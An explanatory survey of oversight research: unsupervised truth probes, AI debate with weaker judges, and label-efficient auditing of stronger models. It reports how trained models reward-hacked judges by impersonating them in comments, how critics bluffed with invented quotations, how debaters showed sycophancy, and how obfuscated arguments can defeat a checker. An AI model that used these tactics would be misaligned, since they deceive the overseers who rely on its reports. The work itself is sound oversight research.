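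Even with accurate probabilities, the most coherent set of answers may not include the most likely answer to each question. In one of their examples, a person has a 30% chance of putting mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Otherwise, the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else, with a 17.5% chance for each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, but mustard on the burger and ketchup on the fries are each more likely than mayonnaise (35% versus 30%).

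### Self-agreement as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use the same idea. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one wrong answer 50%, and other answers 10%. The reward goes to the wrong answer. If training multiplies the wrong answer's odds by seven, its share rises to 87.5% and the right answer's falls to 10%.

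*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewards based on agreement among a model's own answers, or on its confidence, all sharpen the model's initial preferences in this way. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the model gives the same answer to every problem while its reward keeps rising.

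Collapse isn't inevitable. In experiments by He and colleagues, small datasets prevented it, and training could improve reasoning even when the majority answers were wrong. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a maths-specialised model stayed stable on maths with majority voting, while a general model of the same size collapsed on science. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), when label-free training works is still an open question.

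### Two opposite labellings can be equally consistent

True statements don't contradict one another, so a set of labels that contradicts itself must contain a mistake. A set without contradictions can still be wrong. Take two common misconceptions and their denials:

| Statement | What is true | What many people believe |
|---|---|---|
| The colour red makes bulls angry | False | True |
| The colour red doesn't make bulls angry | True | False |
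| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | False | True |
| Goldfish don't forget everything within seconds | True | False |

There are 16 ways to label the four statements, and 12 of them contain a contradiction. Mutual predictability should count against two of the remaining four, because each follows popular belief about one animal and the facts about the other. That leaves the two columns in the table, each of which follows a single concept. A CCS probe that reproduced either column perfectly would have zero loss.

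ICM has to choose between the columns by how well the model can predict each label from the other three. Suppose it predicts each label with probability 0.90 in the true column and 0.95 in the popular one. The logarithms sum to −0.42 and −0.21, so ICM picks the popular beliefs regardless of the facts about bulls or goldfish.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that for any yes/no feature of the questions, however irrelevant, there is a probe that detects it and has zero CCS loss. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and sets p⁻ to the opposite. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so they also ran experiments. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, CCS often learned to detect which word had been added, and its accuracy on whether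 the review was positive fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS learned her opinion, though they acknowledge that it may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched.

A stricter consistency test might exclude irrelevant features such as the presence of the word "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude other people's beliefs, which are also largely consistent. A model must represent many such beliefs to predict internet text. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the problem with a diamond on a pedestal, watched by a camera. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, a "direct translator" reports what the model knows, that the diamond is gone, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the camera would say, that it is still there.

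ICM's score on TruthfulQA is some evidence that a model can favour truth over popular belief. Even with the leaked rule, ICM had to label one group of answers true and the other false. But the rule may have helped there too, because wrong answers often contradict one another and so look less plausible when they are all labelled "true". The misconceptions in TruthfulQA are also ones that people have already identified and corrected in writing, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

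### Three harder tests

Unsupervised elicitation is most useful where nobody knows the answers, which is also where its failures would go unnoticed. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore built harder datasets with known answers. They tested prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 models, using bootstrapping as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. They didn't test methods that fine-tune the model.

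Their first datasets contain features that may be more salient to the model than truth. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This sycophancy cue lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

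Telling the model what to look for didn't solve the problem. When the prompt asked whether political claims from a fact-checking site were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. When a prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

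Unbalanced data is a problem because CCS subtracts average activations. If every solution in the training set is correct, "this is correct" is always true and "this is incorrect" is always false, so the subtraction can remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the wording. CCS did get worse with only correct solutions. The same reasoning applies to training with only incorrect solutions, but CCS did as well or better with those.

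A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Each method's score was how often it rated a safe sequence above a malicious one, and guessing would score 50%. When 99 or 100% of the training data was safe, no purely unsupervised method exceeded 75%. Results were already poor with balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, attributes this to features such as answer length.

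The last dataset mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, which have no correct answer and should get intermediate scores. Canavan and colleagues measured relative confidence:

½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all scores, with both groups weighted equally

This measure is 50% if the two groups have identical scores, and approaches 100% if the political scores cluster around the maths average. Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, although some separated correct from incorrect maths solutions well. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. Some other methods learned only to tell maths from politics, which the artificial mixture made easy.

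### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

One possible remedy is to combine many predictors, in case some of them track truth. Canavan and colleagues combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its accuracy on an easy task. Some ensembles avoided tracking political leaning on the fact-checking data, but the ensembles still tracked toxicity on the online comments. Agreement among probes can't help if most of them track the same wrong feature.

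Another remedy, easy-to-hard training, uses correct labels from a simpler task. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder datasets. The balance of the hard examples can't affect this probe because it never trains on them. It ranked safe computer commands above malicious ones 87% of the time with the 70B model but only 67% with the 8B model. CCS reached 75% with the 8B model when it had balanced data, so the smaller model contained usable information that the probe trained on the easy task missed.

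They also trained probes on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. This sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three challenges. Easy labels can rule out a feature such as political leaning, which doesn't predict which number is larger, but not an accurate model of what people believe, because people get the easy questions right too. Separating what people believe from what is true would require labelled questions that people usually get wrong.

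## Debate: a weaker judge decides between stronger models

In debate, two strong models argue against each other and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides between them, so that the judge doesn't have to take a stronger model's answer on trust. The method relies on the idea that a judge that can't work out an answer may still be able to tell which of two arguments about it is sound.

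### Consultancy and debate

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which stands in for ordinary training on human or AI feedback:

1. A strong model, the consultant, gets a question and an answer to defend. Many experiments assign it the wrong answer half the time.
2. It argues for that answer before the judge.
3. The judge may ask questions and the consultant replies, often over three rounds.
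4. The judge accepts or rejects the answer.

The judge sees only the stronger model's arguments. If the judge can't check them, accepting the answer amounts to assuming that the stronger model is right.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding an opponent:

1. Two debaters, often copies of one model, defend different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and can attack each other's claims.
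3. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
4. In training, one debater's gain is the other's loss.

OpenAI's summary of the proposal explains that debaters can narrow a large dispute down to a claim simple enough to judge directly. Suppose debater A claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,000, and B disagrees. A has to state a total for each half of the pile. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and B points to it. They then split that half the same way, and after ten splits a single receipt is left. The judge has checked ten small additions and one receipt instead of the whole pile.

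Irving and colleagues make the same point with complexity theory. If both debaters play perfectly, a debate could let a judge who can only make quick checks settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, so debate needs assumptions of its own. It assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, and that the judge can and does check the claim on which the dispute ends. At least one debater must also find the mistake, which is less likely when both are copies of one model and share its errors.

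### Early gains came from hidden evidence

The first positive results came from tests in which the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In the usual set-up, described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't. They can show the judge certified quotes from it, which provide a small amount of ground truth. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in debates of this kind run by Khan and colleagues (2024).

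Debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this as a sign that some of the gain came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. They also cite *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), in which a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on maths, code and logic. On those tasks the judge could see the whole problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question itself.

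### When the only adviser is wrong

Rahman and colleagues measured how often a lone consultant talks people out of a right answer. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims about the disease. The consultant was GPT-4o, which could cite sources that the judges couldn't see. It argued for the truth in about half of the 448 sessions:

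| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Being right gave consultants only a modest advantage. Judges changed about 75% of their wrong answers when a correct consultant opposed them, and about 51% of their right answers when a wrong consultant did. Persuasion doesn't explain every change, because judges also abandoned 10% of the right answers that the consultant agreed with. Across the second and fourth rows, judges' accuracy fell from 61% to 37% after they heard a wrong consultant.

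Across all sessions, judges' accuracy barely changed under consultancy (61.4% to 60.0%) because the consultant was wrong half the time, so the gains from right consultants and the losses from wrong ones roughly cancelled out. If a developer's model were usually right, judges would improve on average but still accept many of its mistakes. Debate on the same kinds of claim raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions and 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

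Rahman and colleagues also varied the strength of the consultant, this time with GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as judges. Wrong consultants sharply lowered both judges' accuracy. GPT-4o did better with the stronger consultant and worse with the weaker one, while Qwen was swayed about equally by both, regardless of the quality of their advice.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps if nothing is hidden. A strong model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy, the critic, agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker judge then marks the answer correct or incorrect. In the consultancy version, only the proposer argues, and it defends the answer it chose. This makes consultancy a stronger baseline than one in which the consultant must often defend an answer it wouldn't give.

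They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for recognising correct answers and the F1 for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that accepts too many answers can have a low macro-F1 even when its accuracy is high. For example, if 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

The table gives debate's gain over consultancy. It also shows how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a review of cases where its verdict was right:

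| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS 120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

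The last two differences are not statistically significant. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's gain fell to 7.3 points, because the judge did better under consultancy.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

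Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the others. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better at this than a judge that saw only the answer. The critic in every pairing was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough.

Second, the judge has to check whether a criticism is true, not just summarise it. A blog post about the experiments, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each. One programming problem asked for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program treated some impossible requests as possible. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out that the sizes must add up to at least 2n − 1, so three nodes can't give a total of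 3, the judge worked out that the minimum is 5 and rejected the program.

In the other example, the proposer's program failed when n was 0, and the critic identified the failure. The GPT-OSS judge's table of checks listed a special case for n = 0 that the program did not contain, and the judge confidently dismissed the objection.

The experiment had only five pairings, so these conditions are a plausible explanation but not an established rule. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Both may just be signs of a more capable judge and critic. In a later version of the post, Elasky and colleagues describe the requirement as a capability threshold that the judge must reach.

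Almost all the gain came from the critic's first message, and leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's message became about as good as the critic but no better, scoring within three points of it. The critic's mistakes were mostly approvals of wrong answers, so the judge can still miss errors that both copies of the strong model share.

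### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges on 100 questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers selected the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. These are the judges' accuracies before and after a debate:

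| Judge | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the people who judged debates happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after debate just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but its similar drop after consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) meets it. Either kind of argument may lead this judge to abandon correct answers.

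The comparison between people and models is uneven because most of the models already knew most of the answers and had less room to improve. Carro and colleagues also ran a version whose prompt gave half the model judges a false belief, which brought their starting accuracy close to 50%. GPT-4o's accuracy then rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%, while that of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. Some model judges benefit from debate, so the paper's title overstates the contrast.

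An unchanged average can be misleading, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show. After a debate, judges with a true belief went from 91.4% to 93.4%, and judges with a false belief went from 13.1% to 8.1%. Both groups moved further towards what their prompt had told them.

Using several human judges helped most when they voted independently. Their confidence-weighted votes were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% after it. Letting them discuss the debate before voting added nothing. In panels of copies of one model, discussion mostly produced conformity. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% versus 17.7% in panels of three). In panels that mixed models from different companies, they gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

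### Whether truth is easier to defend

Most experiments count a debater as lying if its assigned answer is false, but the debater may believe the false answer it defends. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore first asked four models which side they took on 145 moral and other subjective questions.

The debaters won more often when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea that sincerity helps, although the judge was also a language model and may have shared their opinions. However, another model rated the debaters' arguments as better written when they argued against their beliefs. When a debater could choose its side and knew the judge's leanings, it tended to choose the judge's side over its own, which is a form of sycophancy. The debater who spoke second in each round also had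 a clear advantage.

A debater's confidence is little help to a judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions and privately estimated their chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% after the first speech to 83% after the last. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more. Even models told that they faced an identical copy and had exactly a 50% chance of winning finished with an average estimate of 57%.

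Unequal debaters add a further difficulty. Suppose the judge picks the true answer with probability

1/(1 + e^−(t + s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the persuasive skills of the debaters who defend the true and the false answer, and t is the advantage of having the truth on one's side. With equal debaters and t = 1, the truth wins 73% of the time. If the debater with the false answer is 1.5 points more skilled, it wins only 38% of the time.

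Using two copies of one model makes s₁ and s₂ equal, so only t matters. This is one reason developers usually use copies, even though copies share their blind spots. More skilled debaters may increase t. Carro and colleagues note that judges in the hidden-story set-up did better when Khan and colleagues selected the debaters' most persuasive arguments.

Two copies of a model can still need different amounts of computation to argue their sides. Elasky and colleagues cite doubly-efficient debate, a theoretical protocol in which an honest debater needs only modest computation and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. They also cite *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate succeeded most often at a given gap in skill, but all four methods became less reliable as the stronger system improved.

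### Training against a judge

The experiments so far use a judge's verdicts but don't train anything on them. Training adds the risk of reward hacking.

This can happen even if the judge is the stronger model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models on primary-school maths, with other models' verdicts as the only reward. A 3B judge at first accepted 27% of the wrong answers from a 0.5B student. Later in training it accepted 86%, and the student's accuracy on test problems had fallen from 33% to 25%. With a 7B judge, the share accepted rose from 16% to 47%, and the student's accuracy did not change. The wrong answers that passed were usually fluent solutions with one slip, such as 5 + 8 + 28 = 31.

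It's less clear whether the gap between student and judge matters, or only the judge's quality. Better judges were fooled less deeply, but in both comparisons Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its student was fooled sooner. Twelve combinations of student and judge were too few to separate the two explanations, and almost no judge was weaker than its student.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that case on hard competition maths. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The student was an early version of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. The debate went as follows:

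1. The student, as "Alice", solves a problem.
2. The same student, as "Bob", reads the solution and criticises it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, r. Bob's is 1 − r.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the one model for both roles.

With plain AI feedback, the judge saw only Alice's solution. The student's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The student learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained these impersonations. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts became less and less accurate.

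With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate for much longer, and the student's accuracy held near its peak:

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.726 |
| Judge with debate | 0.747 |
| Verified answers | 0.773 |

Debate scored 0.747, compared with 0.726 for plain AI feedback and 0.773 for training on verified answers, so it recovered 45% of the gap between the two. The performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong training would instead be measured from the judge's own score, 0.667. On that measure, plain AI feedback recovered 56% of the gap and debate 76%. Both students scored higher than their judge, including the one trained without an opponent.

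How accuracy changed after the peak matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because a developer without verified answers can't tell when accuracy peaks. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer than one that soon drops.

The figures pool just three runs with plain feedback and four with debate, and only one run used verified answers. Debate training also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the student to solve problems, so slower training may explain part of the delay in hacking.

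The team also prompted the student to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. But the test is mild because it doesn't cover deception that neither the opponent nor the judge can catch.

### Critics that mislead the judge

An opponent can exploit a weak judge too. In early runs, the judge favoured length, so Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer and he won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. They think debate training will teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way. However, a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain.

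The limit didn't make Bob honest. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. But his reward was always higher when Alice lost, and by the end he rarely conceded. The judge could then learn nothing from the fact that Bob objected. An objection could help only if the judge checked its content, as in Elasky and colleagues' second condition.

A weaker judge made this worse. When the team stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem. Adding a third turn, in which Alice replied, made the judge more accurate and brought the student's accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. But Alice's replies relied increasingly on capital letters and accusations.

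Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less success. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the student's answers became more accurate, but its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy. The student, a Qwen3 model, could already solve and check most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. That may explain the difference, but the experiments also used different models, datasets and training methods. The two results may also be more similar than they seem, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic misled the judge when it had no word limit.

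Results also conflict on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than plain AI feedback. They cite a contrasting study by Gould and colleagues (2026), who selected the best of many sampled arguments as a substitute for training and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising it added little.

Earlier work had trained debaters to defend assigned answers to questions about stories. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that the first such attempt didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy, but the debaters trained for the 2024 paper did.

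In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with access to the right answers. He soon learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic can therefore identify the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. The judge may be too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

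### Arguments too tangled to check

Debate can fail even with an honest opponent and a careful judge. In the receipts example, B knew the true total of every pile. Suppose instead that exactly one receipt is false, and B knows from a bank statement only that the overall total is wrong. At each split, B has to guess which half contains the false receipt. The chance of guessing right all ten times is 1 in 1,024. After any wrong guess, the debate ends on a genuine receipt and the judge sides with A.

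In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater builds a long argument from steps that each look reasonable, though at least one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false step, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where it is either.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with prover-estimator debate, which no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw:

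1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that the judge can check.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and the estimator predicts that about one is false. It can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which isn't enough to convince the judge. A prover that can't identify the false step can't show that 99% is wrong for any particular step.

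The protection might also keep the judge from accepting a true claim that rests only on a long, fragile chain of steps. If the estimate for each step had been 99.9%, the total would have been 90%, so the verdict on a long chain depends on tiny differences that nobody can estimate reliably. The proof therefore assumes that true answers have stable arguments, meaning arguments whose conclusions hold despite small errors in the estimates.

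It isn't clear how well debate works with real models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on the protocol, using long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but present the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

Judges face a related difficulty when they must rule on an answer rather than the reasoning behind it. In pilot debates on olympiad maths, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could then expose a real error in the reasoning, and a judge who carefully checked that error could still be wrong to reject the answer. They suggest grading such solutions against a list of specific requirements that a critic can dispute and a judge can check one by one.

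## Finding the stronger model's errors with a few trusted answers

Verifying every answer in a training set is usually too expensive, but a developer may be able to pay for a few hundred verified answers. That is enough to estimate how often the stronger model is wrong, and sometimes in which domains. How much the developer learns depends on which answers they choose to verify.

### Auditing the disagreements

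The cheapest audit covers only the questions on which two models differ:

1. Run both models on the same large set of questions.
2. Pick out the questions on which their answers differ and sort them by domain.
3. Draw a random sample from each domain.
4. Obtain ground truth for the sample, without telling the checkers which model gave which answer.
5. Count how often the stronger model is right.

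If it is right on a share p of n sampled disagreements, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In the earlier yes/no example (90% accuracy against 70%), the stronger model is right in 79% of the disagreements. With 300 labels, the margin of error for that figure is 4.6 percentage points. If the developer divides the 300 labels equally among six domains, the margin in each is about 11 points.

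Within a domain, it may be enough to know whether the stronger model wins more than half of the disagreements. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for the similar problem of finding which of two models people prefer. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, you need about 2.63/δ² judgements, where δ is the distance of the true rate from 50%. By that rule, a domain where the stronger model wins 79% of disagreements needs about 31 labels, one where it wins 39% needs about 217, and one where it wins 45% needs more than 1,000. Lee recommends first estimating δ with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements.

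Labelling the questions on which models disagree is useful because questions on which they agree add the same amount to both scores. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026), labelling every disagreement determined which candidate was most accurate in all 108 conditions, but never determined which was best on a score for models that can decline to answer when unsure.

The F1 score, often used for judges, has the same problem, as *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows. Suppose judges A and B grade ten answers, four of which are correct. Both pass the same three and fail the same four, and A passes the remaining three while B fails them. Only one of those remaining three is correct, so B is the more accurate judge. Which judge has the higher F1 depends on where the other three correct answers fall. If both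 judges failed them, A does (0.20 to 0). If both passed them, B does (0.86 to 0.80).

In tests on 3,200 pairs of simple classifiers, with 500 items per pair, about 75 labels were enough on average to choose a classifier whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the better one's. About 55 of those labels went to items on which the two classifiers disagreed, and about 20 to items on which they agreed.

### Mistakes that both models make

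An audit of disagreements can't find a mistake that both models make in the same way. In the yes/no example, such mistakes affect 3% of all questions if errors are independent, and 10% if the weaker model makes every error the stronger one makes.

Real models can fall well short of independence. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, compared two models from around the start of 2025 on 321 questions from the American medical licensing exam. These are their results for DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, and OpenAI's o1 pro:

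| | Questions | DeepSeek-R1 right | DeepSeek-R1 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models disagreed | 64 | 53 | 11 |
| The models agreed | 257 | 244 | 13 |

DeepSeek-R1 was right in 83% of the disagreements, with a 95% interval of 72 to 90%. But on 13 of the 24 questions it got wrong, o1 pro gave the same wrong answer, so labelling every disagreement would have missed more than half of DeepSeek-R1's errors. Both models were wrong on 15 questions, including two where they gave different wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about five.

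The developer therefore needs to check a random sample of the agreements too. If n checked items contain no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, because the chance of finding no errors at a true rate of e is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. With the same confidence, 60 agreements without an error rule out error rates above about 5%, and 300 rule out rates above about 1%.

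To estimate the stronger model's overall error rate, the developer weights each group by its size:

error rate = (share of agreements × error rate in agreements) + (share of disagreements × error rate in disagreements)

In the yes/no example with independent errors, this is 0.66 × 4.5% + 0.34 × 20.6%, or 10%. The estimate is most precise when the labels are divided in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results (Neyman allocation), which here means an equal split. With 300 labels in each group, the margin is 2.2 points, compared with 2.4 for 600 labels drawn at random from all the questions. The gain is small, but the developer also learns each group's error rate.

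The spread within each group isn't known in advance, so *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates it with a smaller model. On a corrected version of the MMLU test, 144 labels chosen this way were as informative about a 9B Qwen model as 200 chosen at random. A smaller model from the same family may be a poor guide to mistakes that both models make confidently.

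Another way to save labels is to use what is already known about one of the models. In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) compared an old and a new network that screen heart recordings for an irregular rhythm. Experts labelled only the 307 of 4,302 recordings on which the networks disagreed. For the rest, the researchers assumed that the old network's error rates from an earlier study still held.

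They estimated that the new network correctly rejected 87.5% of false alarms, close to the 88.9% they found in a second, fully labelled dataset. However, they had assumed that the old network rejected 72.7% of false alarms, and in the second dataset it rejected 81.4%. The improvement was therefore 14.8 points in the first dataset and 7.5 in the second, so the close match may have been partly luck.

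### Correcting a judge's scores

Labels can also show how far to trust a model judge. The developer needs two rates: the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of wrong answers that it passes. If the judge passes a share s of all answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

(s − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

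*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers (its TPR) and 30% of incorrect ones (its FPR). If it passes 60% of a student's answers, the student's corrected accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. This judge's raw scores are too high for students whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for those above it.

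The correction applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which of the passed answers are wrong, so it can't fix the rewards a student receives for individual answers.

The correction can also be less precise than ignoring the judge. With 100 correct and 100 wrong labelled answers and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the corrected estimate of 50% has a margin of error of 8.9 points. Estimating the student's accuracy directly from 200 random labels gives a margin of 6.9 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can be more precise than the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

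With few labels, the estimated rates may be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes constrained maximum likelihood, which estimates the student's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. It chooses the three values that make all the labels and verdicts most probable, but keeps the judge's rates within ranges that the labelled data supports. For example, if a judge flags 16 of 20 known failures, the method keeps its estimate of the judge's detection rate between roughly 67% and 87%.

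In the paper's tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But the estimate is biased if the allowed range excludes the true rate. When failures are rare, a mistake about how often the judge flags good answers affects the estimate most, because most answers are good.

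### Prediction-powered inference

The formula above relies on the judge and uses labels to correct it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, can instead start from the labels and use the judge to make them more precise. In its weighted form, the estimate is

L + w (J_all − J_lab)

Here L is the true share of correct answers in a random labelled sample, J_lab is the share of that sample the judge passes, and J_all is the share of all answers it passes. The weight w depends on how informative the judge is. Suppose 51% of the labelled answers are correct, and the judge passes 62% of the labelled sample but 60% of all answers. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so with w = 1 the estimate drops to 49%. If the judge is useless, w is close to 0 and the estimate stays near 51%.

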